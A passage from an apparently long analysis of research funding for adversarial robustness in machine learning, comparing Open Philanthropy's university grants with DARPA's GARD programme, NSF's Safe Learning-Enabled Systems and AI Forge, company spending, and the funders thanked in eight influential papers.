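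DARPA also paid for robustness research through programmes other than GARD. For fiscal 2020 it requested $16.5 million for a new effort, Foundational Artificial Intelligence Science, whose aims included making AI systems less vulnerable. GARD grew out of Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme that had received $19 million in fiscal 2018. DARPA also spent $17 million a year on Young Faculty Awards, two-year grants for junior professors in fifteen subjects. Only part of this money, an unknown share, went to work related to adversarial examples. The GARD estimate leaves all of it out, so it probably understates DARPA's spending on the subject.

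Funding for the main AI project in DARPA's applied-research budget also grew, from $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 to $161.2 million in the fiscal 2020 request. DefenseScoop reported that DARPA invested more than $2 billion in AI between 2018 and 2024 through a campaign called AI Next. The central estimate of GARD's cost is about 4% of that amount. DARPA could easily have afforded every grant on Open Philanthropy's list, but that doesn't show it would have been willing to make them.

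### How much of GARD reached universities

A budget line gives the cost of a whole programme, and DARPA hires companies and evaluators as well as professors. In its call for bids, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA expected to make several awards in one technical area and one in the other, and it could use procurement contracts, grants or other kinds of agreement. One award went to a team led by Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort in which it was the prime contractor, meaning that it held the contract and Georgia Tech was its partner. Counting the full value of that contract as university research would overstate the university total.

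Some of the money paid for work other than new research. DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and software tools that GARD had produced for evaluating defences. Engineers had to build and maintain these, and outside researchers could use them for free, which helped university groups that received no GARD funding. In the final year DARPA also planned to hand its results to other parts of the Defense Department, so part of the $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 was for that transfer. DefenseScoop reports that some tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

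The budget books do not show how much of GARD's money went to universities. Open Philanthropy's awards to American universities, spread over three years, come to $1.7 million a year, which is 10% of GARD's fiscal 2020 request and 17% of its fiscal 2024 request. If GARD stayed near its 2020 level, philanthropy would have matched its spending at universities only if they received about a tenth of the programme's money or less. A share that small seems unlikely for a programme in DARPA's basic-research budget that included several research teams, but a quarter or a third would be unsurprising. The gap between the two funders' spending at university laboratories is therefore much narrower than the headline budgets suggest.

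### NSF and the companies

NSF has no budget line for adversarial robustness. Professors who study it compete for grants in general programmes on computer security, machine learning or computer vision, so anyone who wants a total must read the abstracts of individual awards and decide which ones count. The total could easily be several times larger if it includes projects on secure or reliable machine learning rather than only those about adversarial examples.

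The clearest case is the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a group of universities led by Penn State. In 2018, NSF committed about $10 million to it over five years. At about $2 million a year, this one award is almost as large as the generous estimate for all sixteen of Open Philanthropy's grants. The centre also studied other weaknesses of machine learning, so somewhat less than the full amount belongs in the comparison.

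For an individual professor, a grant from Open Philanthropy could be nearly as large as one from NSF, or even larger. NSF's CAREER awards, its best-known grants for new faculty, have long had a minimum of $400,000 over five years in most fields, or $80,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's typical grant of $110,000 a year was substantial by that standard. A young professor might have had to win an NSF competition to replace it. NSF's overall budget doesn't show whether that professor would have won.

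NSF later ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy, and both contributed money. Counting the whole programme as NSF spending would exaggerate the public share, and counting Open Philanthropy's contribution under both funders would count the same dollars twice.

The total value of companies' gifts to universities is hard to calculate, because papers that acknowledge a gift rarely give the amount. Individual gifts are easier to estimate. Google designed its faculty research awards to support roughly one graduate student for a year, so two or three awards would be worth about as much as one year of a typical Open Philanthropy grant.

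Companies' in-house research is probably the largest expense in the whole field, but companies don't publish how much they spend on it. Their accounts combine the salaries of people working on adversarial examples with the cost of search engines, phones and everything else under research and development. Researchers also change subjects without anyone announcing a new budget, and the computers used to train robust models may be used for other work on the same day.

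For a rough estimate, suppose a research scientist costs a company $400,000 a year, including salary, benefits and computing. This figure is invented but not unreasonably high. Six such scientists would cost $2.4 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's sixteen awards provided annually. If a few dozen people across the industry were working on adversarial robustness full time, companies were spending about as much as DARPA or more.

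Company and government spending also overlap. Intel's GARD work belongs in DARPA's total and should not count again as Intel's own contribution. The same applies to any public money that helped Google or IBM build the programme's testing tools.

### Was public money much larger?

In the table below, GARD's dollar amounts for fiscal 2021 to 2023 and both of its totals are estimates.

| Funder and programme | Years | Total | Per year | Kind of figure |
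|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, sixteen university awards | Known starts 2021 to 2023 | $6.6m | About $2.2m over three years | Awarded |
| DARPA, GARD | Fiscal 2019 | $6.1m | $6.1m | Planned |
| DARPA, GARD | Fiscal 2020 | $17.2m | $17.2m | Requested |
| DARPA, GARD | Fiscal 2021 to 2023 | $30m to $77m | $10m to $25.6m | Estimated |
| DARPA, GARD | Fiscal 2024 | $10m | $10m | Requested |
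| DARPA, GARD | Fiscal 2025 | None | None | Requested |
| DARPA, GARD in all | Fiscal 2019 to 2024 | $63m to $110m | $11m to $18m | Estimated |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | Fiscal 2018 to 2020 | $58.8m | $19.6m | Actual, planned and requested in turn |
| NSF, Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | Five years from 2018 | About $10m | About $2m | Awarded |
| Companies, in-house research | All years | Unknown | Unknown | No public figure |

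Over its lifetime, GARD probably cost ten to seventeen times as much as Open Philanthropy's sixteen awards. If every borderline grant counts in full, the lower end falls to about seven. Including NSF's spending would widen the gap. The common belief that public funding was much larger in total is therefore correct, even without counting company spending.

The gap in spending varies from year to year. Before fiscal 2019, DARPA had no programme devoted to adversarial robustness, and none of Open Philanthropy's dated robustness awards had begun. In fiscal 2019 and 2020, DARPA planned or requested $23.3 million for GARD. Open Philanthropy's only dated award in those two years went to Steinhardt. It was worth $370,000 a year and covered several subjects, including robustness. Some of the eight undated grants may also belong to those years, but together they total $4.6 million.

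Going by the available dates, DARPA committed to adversarial robustness research before most of the philanthropic money arrived. So Open Philanthropy can hardly have saved a field that the government had overlooked, though it may have saved particular projects within it.

Philanthropic spending probably peaked between 2021 and 2023. Even if it reached $2.2 million a year, a generous estimate, GARD's estimated budget was 4.5 to 12 times as large. By fiscal 2025 the comparison between the Pentagon and Open Philanthropy had reversed, because the Pentagon requested no money for GARD while some of Open Philanthropy's money was still unspent. Xiao's grant, for example, was due to run until August 2025, and nine-tenths of it was unspent in early 2024.

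How far public funding for American university laboratories exceeded Open Philanthropy's depends on how DARPA divided its money. If GARD cost $17.2 million a year and universities received a third of it, they had $7.7 million a year from GARD and NSF's centre together, about four and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave them. If they received only a tenth of GARD, they had $3.7 million, a little over twice what Open Philanthropy gave. Both ratios leave out every other NSF award on the subject, so the true ones were higher. Calling public funding "much larger" is fair if universities received a third of GARD, but an exaggeration if they received a tenth and NSF's other awards were few.

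These ratios show that other funders had money for the subject, which rules out one simple defence of the grants. A typical grant cost $110,000 a year, less than 1% of GARD's fiscal 2020 request. If other funders would not have supported the same work, the reason must be what they were willing to fund, whom they chose, or when they decided. The ratios are weak evidence of whether a grant displaced other funding in any particular laboratory, because a foundation's marginal effect does not depend on its share of the field.

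### Funding since GARD

Most of the commitments in the table have now run out. The three-year awards from 2021 would have ended in 2024 unless the universities took longer to spend them, and Xiao's would have ended a year later. DARPA has continued to fund AI research on a much larger scale. The president's fiscal 2025 budget included $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI, according to DefenseScoop. Trustworthiness covers far more than resistance to adversarial examples, so the total doesn't show how much of GARD's former budget still went to that subject.

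Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety has also grown larger than the old robustness grants. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million, six times the value of the sixteen university awards. Adversarial machine learning was one of many subjects on its list. Even a tenth of the $40 million would have been more than half of what those awards provided over several years.

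At about the same time, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion, but a professor deciding in 2025 whether to take on students could not have known that it would. With GARD finished and NSF's budget in doubt, a private grant for robustness in 2025 was less likely to replace public money than the same grant in 2021.

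## Programme documents: what the money was for

A large public budget makes a private grant unnecessary only if the public funder would have paid for the same work. DARPA and NSF explain what they will pay for in long public calls for proposals, while many of Open Philanthropy's grant notices are only a few sentences long. None of these documents proves what researchers did, since they can depart from a plan once they have the money, but a call for proposals is good evidence of what a funder would have turned down.

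### What DARPA wanted from GARD

DARPA published its call for GARD proposals on 12 February 2019 and closed it on 11 April. It told bidders to assume a December start and a 48-month programme, with a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each. It would not fund small improvements to current practice or defences against one particular attack. It complained that researchers kept building such defences and attackers kept getting round them.

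The programme called for three kinds of team. Theory teams would study why models are vulnerable and work out how well a defence could perform in given conditions. Defence teams would build general algorithms and submit them for testing. A separate evaluation team would build the testbed, and no organisation could win both that job and a research award, since it would then be evaluating its own work.

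Every research team had to study still images, and also audio, video or both. DARPA wanted image collections at least as large as ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs, because it thought much earlier work had used data too simple to be informative. The attacks would include digital ones, which alter the image file, and physical ones, which alter the object being filmed or photographed, for example by putting stickers on a street sign. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. Later phases would add systems with several cameras, systems that combine sound with pictures, and defences that adapt during an attack.

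DARPA was building on an established line of work. In its call, DARPA described "optimization-based adversarial training" as a promising defence because it should hold against any attack within a set size. Mądry and his co-authors had put this approach into its standard form in 2017. DARPA objected that training was slow and that the defence protected only against changes that were small by one chosen measure. A sticker, for instance, changes a few pixels a great deal and may get through a defence against faint changes to every pixel. DARPA still suggested the "Madry defense" as the baseline that new defences should beat.

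It measured progress with two ratios. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with the baseline defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. Then

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P) and DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that the new defence recovers. DIBD is the new defence's recovery divided by the baseline defence's. For images, the goals were a DFOM of 0.3 and a DIBD of 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. If an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% and the baseline defence brings it back to 34%, a new defence that reaches 70% scores 0.75 and 2.5, which is enough for the second phase. The third phase would require more than 86%.

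These goals were very ambitious. Assuming an attack reduces an ordinary model's accuracy to almost nothing, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection has a DFOM of about 0.76, and CIFAR-10 pictures are much simpler than the ones DARPA had in mind. For sound and video, the final DIBD goal was 100, which a team could reach only if the baseline recovered at most 1% of the lost accuracy. DARPA evidently thought that existing defences barely worked on sound or video.

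DARPA would not pay for research on stolen data, ordinary cybersecurity, random noise, or methods that only detect attacks. It also ruled out inventing new attacks. Teams had to test their defences against attacks that others had already published, and the evaluation team would add new ones to the testbed as they appeared. GARD therefore depended on new attacks that it did not pay anyone to invent.

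### What GARD produced

The main tool in DARPA's public release of December 2021 was Armory, which lets a researcher run known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions and then vary the scenario. Armory relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. The APRICOT dataset is for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Google Research contributed a set of defences it knew were broken, so that people could practise finding the faults.

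Academics were already using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to share work before GARD adopted it. GARD, which was publicly funded, paid to improve the library and add datasets. The question of what a grant added therefore applies to public money as well as philanthropy.

By 2024 DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said at an online event that the office could adapt them for military use, according to DefenseScoop. He also said some of the new algorithms had come from work with Google researchers. Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", but did not say whether any had met the goals for the third phase.

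### What the philanthropic grants asked for

Open Philanthropy's robustness grants came with much shorter descriptions. The notices for the grants to Kolter, Mądry and Tsipras, and Good Ventures' notice for Ludwig Schmidt's, give little more than the names, sum, term and subject. None mentions phases, numerical goals, datasets or software to hand over. The foundation's agreements with the universities may have included reporting requirements, but if so the foundation did not publish them.

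The reasons for choosing a particular person seldom appear either. One exception is a $100,000 gift to Stanford, not among the sixteen awards counted earlier, for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered Tramèr "a very strong PhD student" who was already doing excellent work. It thought the field was a promising way to check that models are "doing the right thing" in general, because such research examines how they perform in the worst case. Tramèr was already working on the subject before the gift, though the money could still have let him do more of this research or stay on the subject longer.

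A foundation that sets no milestones can still judge the results when it decides whether to give again, and Open Philanthropy gave Aditi Raghunathan a second award. Losing the next grant is a weaker sanction than failing a DARPA review, but the researcher can change plans during the current grant.

Open Philanthropy paid $2,351 for four researchers' technology costs. DARPA could hardly have handled a payment that small. A full bid for its GARD programme could include 25 pages of technical plans and a separate volume on costs, and writing one would have taken more than $2,351 worth of the researchers' time.

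The following table compares the two sets of terms.

| | DARPA's GARD | Open Philanthropy's university grants |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General defences, theory and testing, for images plus audio or video | Adversarial robustness or the security of machine learning, with few further limits |
| New attacks | Excluded | No published exclusion |
| Goals | Numerical goals for defences in each phase | None published |
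| Reporting | Monthly calls and financial reports, quarterly technical reports, reviews twice a year | None published |
| Who could get the money | Winners of an open competition, including companies and some foreign groups | Researchers whom the foundation's staff chose to support |
| When | One deadline, in April 2019 | Known awards from January 2021 to January 2023, others undated |

### Where the two funders overlapped

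Both funders would pay for general defences and for theory, and the difference in freedom for theorists was smaller than the table suggests. DARPA encouraged its theory teams to use the testbed but didn't require it. It counted publishable papers as progress and expected to place no restrictions on publication. A professor who wanted to understand why models fail on altered photographs could have written a credible bid to DARPA, though the plan would also have needed to cover audio or video.

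Only GARD was likely to pay for the parts that needed engineers and equipment, such as the testbed, the physical trials and the work on several sensors at once. A grant that covers two doctoral students is too small for that. Open Philanthropy could support someone whose main interest was inventing new attacks, which GARD could not. Such a grant would not have displaced GARD money, and it might have helped the programme, because each newly published attack gave the evaluation team a harder test. It might still have displaced money from NSF or a company, because Google researchers had been publishing attacks since 2013.

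The two funders differed more in timing than in subject. A new laboratory looking for money in August 2021, when Tsipras's grant was made, had missed GARD's deadline by more than two years. Its leader could perhaps have joined a team that already had a contract, but could not have bid for a new one. GARD was therefore seldom a realistic alternative for the awards of 2021 to 2023, and any displacement more likely involved NSF, a company or another DARPA programme. The undated grants could be different. If Mądry's $1.43 million was awarded while GARD was still choosing its teams, he could have chosen between the two.

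Even then, the field would have lost little. GARD's money was set aside for robustness, so if Mądry had passed up a contract, DARPA could have given the money to another robustness team. That puts r, the share of freed money that stays in the subject, close to one in the earlier formula. If r was 0.9 and 60% of his grant replaced money he would have had from GARD, the grant would still have added about $1.34 million to robustness research. The loss would be larger if the other team was much weaker than Mądry's, which is quite possible given how much later work built on his 2017 paper.

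### A gift from a foundation to the government

The clearest candidate for crowding in is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), an NSF programme to which Open Philanthropy contributed directly. It recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers working on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. This sum is about three-quarters of the value of all sixteen university awards.

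NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), that February. It promised $20 million over two yearly rounds and expected to make about nine awards in each. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The foundation's $5 million was probably part of the $20 million, because NSF required grantees to acknowledge that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied some of the funds. If so, NSF put in the other $15 million.

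NSF required applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. It returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on any one of these points. The larger projects also had to include experiments on a real system. This was closer to DARPA's way of working than to Open Philanthropy's brief notices, though NSF let applicants choose the system and the standard of safety.

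The SLES list of exclusions rules out work on adversarial robustness: "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". NSF may have excluded this work to avoid overlap with its existing programmes on computer security. The programme did cover robustness to rare events, unfamiliar surroundings and human error. SLES therefore can't count as a case of philanthropy bringing public money into adversarial robustness, although it might count as one for AI safety more broadly.

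The exclusion was not absolute in practice, because some methods serve both purposes. A tool that proves no small change to a network's input will alter its output is useful whether the change comes from an attacker or from rain on a camera lens. A researcher could develop such a tool under SLES, and someone else could later use it in a certified defence against adversarial examples. Nobody has measured this possible side benefit of the programme.

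NSF announced $10.9 million of awards to 11 projects, or about $990,000 each on average. Judging by the total and the number of projects, this was probably the first of the two rounds. At least five of the projects concern autonomous machines or infrastructure, including home robots, self-driving cars and power grids. A Harvard team proposed checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT, and a team at Wisconsin-Madison would work on recognising data unlike the data a model was trained on. The project that sounds closest to adversarial robustness, at the University of Virginia, would test self-driving software with "adversarial scenarios". These are rare but realistic traffic situations in which the software might fail, and they need not involve an attack on the car.

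NSF ran the reviews and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no vote, but they could observe, read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and receive the grantees' reports. Neither organisation's employees could take part in any proposal. Open Philanthropy picked the people it funded through its university grants, but here it gave up that power in return for a share in a much larger programme.

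The foundation may have had more influence on the text of the call. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted researchers to prevent, a long-standing worry among people concerned about advanced AI but a less common one in control engineering. It also refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate at standard tasks. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the AI safety research site AI Alignment Forum, welcomed this as a way to exclude work that would mostly make AI more capable. A reader of the copy on the related site LessWrong disagreed, pointing out that the rule would still admit tools for understanding models, even if they turned out to be more useful for improving those models. The wording suggests that the foundation's concerns reached NSF, but some of NSF's own staff may have shared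 them.

### Would NSF have run the programme anyway?

How much the $5 million added to safety research depends on what NSF would have done without it. Let n be the amount, in millions of dollars, that NSF would then have spent on the programme, and let q be the share of NSF's money that would go to similar research if it were not in the programme. The net addition to safety research, in millions, is

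5 + (15 − n) × (1 − q).

The first term is the foundation's money. The second is the change in NSF's spending on the programme, minus the part that would have paid for similar research anyway. The table uses an invented value of 0.2 for q.

| What NSF would have done without the gift | n | Added to safety research | Added per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full programme on its own | 20 | $1 million | $0.20 |
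| Run it with only the $15 million it put in | 15 | $5 million | $1.00 |
| Run it at half the size | 10 | $9 million | $1.80 |
| Not run it | 0 | $17 million | $3.40 |

In the first row, the gift freed $5 million of NSF's money, and NSF spent a fifth of it on safety research. In the last row, the gift brought in $15 million of public money, of which $3 million would have paid for similar work anyway. That public money would have done some good in other parts of computer science, so the gain to science as a whole is smaller than the gain to safety research.

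The effect on adversarial robustness is close to zero in every row and could be negative. If NSF took its $15 million from general computer science funding, and 1% of that money would otherwise have gone to adversarial robustness, the field lost $150,000.

The best evidence on which row is right is the Alignment Forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. It reports that NSF's announcement followed "a year of negotiation" and describes Open Philanthropy's support as "essential to creating this opportunity", which points to the last row. The long negotiation also suggests that NSF was not about to launch the same programme alone. But the statement comes in a note of thanks, where people tend to be generous, and it doesn't explain what NSF would have done if the foundation had refused.

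However, some evidence suggests that NSF might have funded similar work without SLES. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists SLES as one of several federal efforts on robust computing. Another is NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems programme, which funds research on machines controlled by software. Safety and robustness were becoming central to that programme as those machines began to use AI. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most SLES investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its requirements). Many could have applied to the older programme with much the same project. If half of NSF's $15 million would have gone to similar research through that programme, q is 0.5 and the last row falls from $17 million to $12.5 million.

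NSF might also have taken up AI safety through another scheme. In the comments on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a reader noted that NSF's separate Convergence Accelerator was then choosing its next topics and might include AI safety. If that programme had begun a year or two later, the gift would still deserve some credit for the earlier start.

NSF probably would not have run this programme in 2023 without the foundation, but it would have funded a fair amount of the same research under other names. The gift therefore probably added more than its own $5 million to safety research, though less than the full $20 million.

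NSF has since archived *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* and no longer takes proposals for it. If NSF had continued funding the programme with its own money after the two rounds, that would have been good evidence of lasting crowding in. The fact that it didn't is weaker evidence against, because the call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 NSF faced a proposal to cut its budget by more than half.

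The programme did bring researchers together. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop, summarised in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, where the programme's investigators met specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. Chaowei Xiao, who had taken his Open Philanthropy robustness grant with him to Wisconsin, also attended. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, including poisoned training data and prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards. NSF had excluded this subject from the original call, and by the time of the workshop SLES had no further rounds to pay for it. The participants also argued that government should fund safety research because companies find it hard to make money from safety.

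### AI Forge

The US government returned to adversarial robustness a year later, when DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. They developed the programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three subjects: interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control (making sure the systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness. The third now covers deliberate attacks on systems much more capable than the image classifiers of 2019.

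DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that would last up to a year. It was not yet a call for proposals, so the terms could change. Each university could send only one response, which a senior official had to approve. DARPA expected each project's lead researchers to be US citizens or permanent residents, and it wanted participants to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably as open-source software. DARPA says it received nearly 130 responses.

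DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide to the research problems, traces the programme to a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan for a "technology development program led by DARPA" on these three subjects. The guide also draws on conversations with the plan's authors and on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA says it is spending public money because these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". NSF gave the same reason in its announcement.

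None of the documents mentions a foundation among the programme's sources, although Open Philanthropy and other safety donors had been paying for work on the same subjects for years. Philanthropy might have had an indirect effect, for example by training people who later advised the government, but there is no direct evidence that it did. People concerned about AI safety took an interest once the programme existed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, passed on a letter about the programme from Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, and praised the effort to bring government, universities and companies together. The post came after DARPA had settled the three subjects, so it can't show where they came from.

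AI Forge affects what a new private grant would add. Its smallest projects would bring a university about seven times as much in a year as a typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant did. A foundation that offers money to a well-known American professor now runs a greater risk of paying for work DARPA would have funded. The risk is lower for groups outside the United States, researchers who don't meet the citizenship rule, and doctoral students who need support for more than a year.

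## Papers and laboratory histories: what grantees did before and after

A call for proposals shows what a funder was willing to support, while researchers name the funders who did pay at the end of their papers. NSF and many other funders require this, so the lists are fairly dependable, though short. Each grantee's earlier papers show whether Open Philanthropy chose people who were already working on robustness, and who else was supporting them.

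### Who paid for eight influential papers

Eight papers from 2017 to 2020 cover much of what later researchers built on. The first is Mądry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced certified defences that a network could learn during training. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) brought certified defences to ImageNet photographs by classifying many noisy copies of a picture and taking a vote.

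*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got round seven. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that models rely on certain patterns in photographs because they predict the right label well, even though a tiny alteration can reverse them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra training pictures make models more robust even if nobody has labelled them. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that Bunzel calls the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

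| Paper | Public funders thanked | Companies thanked | Foundations and universities thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | NSF (two grants) | Google | Sloan Foundation |
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | DARPA (Young Faculty Award) | None | None |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | NSF (student fellowship) | None | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | NSF | Qualcomm | Hewlett Foundation, through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |
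| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | None | Bosch | None |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | NSF, Office of Naval Research | Google | Open Philanthropy (an award and a fellowship), Sloan Foundation, Stanford |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2019 | NSF (six grants) | Microsoft, Intel, IBM (through a joint laboratory with MIT), Analog Devices | None |
| *RobustBench*, 2020 | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, NSF (two grants), Army Research Office, Army Research Laboratory, Office of Naval Research | None | Schmidt DataX Fund, Princeton E-ffiliates Partnership |

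The authors thanked NSF in six of the eight papers, companies in five and safety philanthropy in two. These are well-known papers from well-known groups, so two in eight can't be used to estimate philanthropy's share of the whole field. In five papers the authors also thanked private foundations with no particular interest in advanced AI, such as Sloan, which supports promising young scientists in many subjects. Comparing Open Philanthropy with only DARPA, NSF and companies leaves these foundations out.

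The table also shows that both funders began supporting robustness research earlier than the budget records suggest. DARPA's Young Faculty Award to Kolter has a fiscal 2017 award number, so the agency was paying for this research two years before it called for GARD proposals. Open Philanthropy's first dated award on the list of sixteen was in January 2021, but Raghunathan and colleagues thanked it for partial support of a paper that came out in January 2018. That money went to a Stanford group under an award that isn't on the list, so the list understates the foundation's support for the subject.

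### What the thanks leave out

Authors rarely say how much each funder gave. Carmon and colleagues named six organisations, any of which might have paid a student for two years or a professor for part of a summer. They matched funders to people but listed no support for one co-author, Ludwig Schmidt. Ilyas and colleagues listed six NSF grants and four companies without saying whom each one supported. Cohen and colleagues reported only that Bosch supported Cohen, so readers can't tell who paid for the other two authors' time.

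The eight papers in the table contain 31 acknowledgements of funders, and removing any one funder might have delayed the work, made it smaller or made no difference. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2018 Stanford paper with two others, had fellowships from NSF and the Hertz Foundation. Such fellowships let students choose their subject, so he could probably have worked on certified defences without any safety money. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he hardly needed a grant to interest him in the problem.

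A funder may not have known that it was supporting robustness research. NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which the professor applied. Mądry and colleagues thanked NSF for grants 1553428 and 1111109, so the proposals date from fiscal 2015 and 2011. The older proposal went in more than two years before Szegedy and his co-authors described adversarial examples in deep networks, so NSF can't have made that grant with this subject in mind. The researchers used some of their money for other work to follow a new interest.

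If professors can move general grants into robustness, they can also move them out when a foundation starts paying for it. The foundation's money then displaces other funding inside the laboratory, where no other funder's records would show it. The professor, rather than NSF, decides how much of the freed money stays in robustness research.

### Two results that other groups also reached

Both of the papers that thank Open Philanthropy had a close rival. The first, by Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford, had a rival in a paper by Wong and Kolter, who were working on the same problem at the same time. Finding the exact worst permitted alteration to an image takes too long to repeat throughout training, so each team calculated an upper limit on the damage any permitted alteration could do and trained the network to lower that limit. The Stanford group used semidefinite programming and Wong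 and Kolter used linear programming, both standard methods of optimisation. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the other paper appeared shortly after the first version of theirs.

The two teams tested their methods on handwritten digits, letting an attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. The Stanford network was guaranteed to keep its error rate under such attacks to at most 35%. Wong and Kolter guaranteed at most 5.8% with a deeper network, which they trained in about five hours on a single graphics card. With networks of the same design, the guarantees were closer, at 35% for the Stanford method and 26% for Wong and Kolter's. So without the Stanford paper, the field would still have had a trainable certified defence, funded by DARPA, almost as soon.

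The Stanford work did more than duplicate Wong and Kolter's, however. Each team's method gave a nearly useless bound on the other's network. Stanford's semidefinite method could guarantee only that the error on Wong and Kolter's network would stay below 93%, and their linear method gave a bound of 99% for Stanford's. The Stanford group then improved its approach, and *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported meaningful guarantees for three networks trained with other methods. Without the group, this line of research might have started much later.

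The other case is the work on unlabelled pictures by Carmon and colleagues, who trained an ordinary model, used it to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled pictures, and then ran adversarial training on the labelled and unlabelled pictures together. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabelled pictures raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%. The true labels would have given 86.4%. Three other groups independently studied unlabelled data at the same time. One of them, led by Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind, used much the same method and got comparable results. Carmon's group went further by showing that unlabelled pictures also improve certified defences.

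Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the argument applies equally to DARPA, whose grant to Kolter also paid for something another group was about to publish. Still, if a funder did cause one of these papers, it probably brought the main idea forward by weeks or months. When Open Philanthropy paid the technology costs of Steinhardt and three others, it expected the money to "accelerate progress". That is about the most a funder could claim for a typical robustness paper. A grant could have a longer effect by keeping someone in the field for a whole career.

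### Laboratories that were already established

By January 2021, Mądry and Kolter had been publishing on robustness for more than three years and had written an online tutorial on it together. Mądry's 2017 paper lists support from NSF, Google and Sloan. A 2019 paper he co-wrote lists six NSF grants and support from four companies, although some of that money may have been for his co-authors. Both papers list NSF grant 1553428. Mądry would very likely have kept working on robustness without Open Philanthropy.

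Mądry's publications before the award show that he would have continued his robustness research without the grant, but they don't show on what scale. He might have done less. A professor with more good applicants than places can use extra money to take on more students, and this grant was large enough for about eight at a time. The fewer of those eight NSF and the companies would otherwise have paid for, the more the grant added to his group's work.

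Kolter's case is less clear. DARPA's Young Faculty Awards last two years, so his had probably run out by about 2019 or 2020. Bosch was funding one of his students in 2019. Open Philanthropy's notice is undated, which makes the effect of its grant harder to judge. A grant that arrived while DARPA was still paying could have freed some of DARPA's money for other projects. If it came a year after the award ended, it may have filled a gap, though a professor with his record would have had a good chance of finding the money elsewhere.

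Other established grantees also had support. David Wagner's attack paper with Athalye and Carlini had money from NSF, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation, although GARD would not pay for new attacks. Matthias Hein, one of the researchers behind *RobustBench*, had grants from the German research ministry and the German Research Foundation, and had been publishing on formal guarantees of robustness since 2017. His group's paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) supplied the set of attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses.

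For all these professors, a substantial share of the grant probably replaced other money, but not necessarily the whole grant, since none of them had unlimited funds.

### Researchers who were starting out

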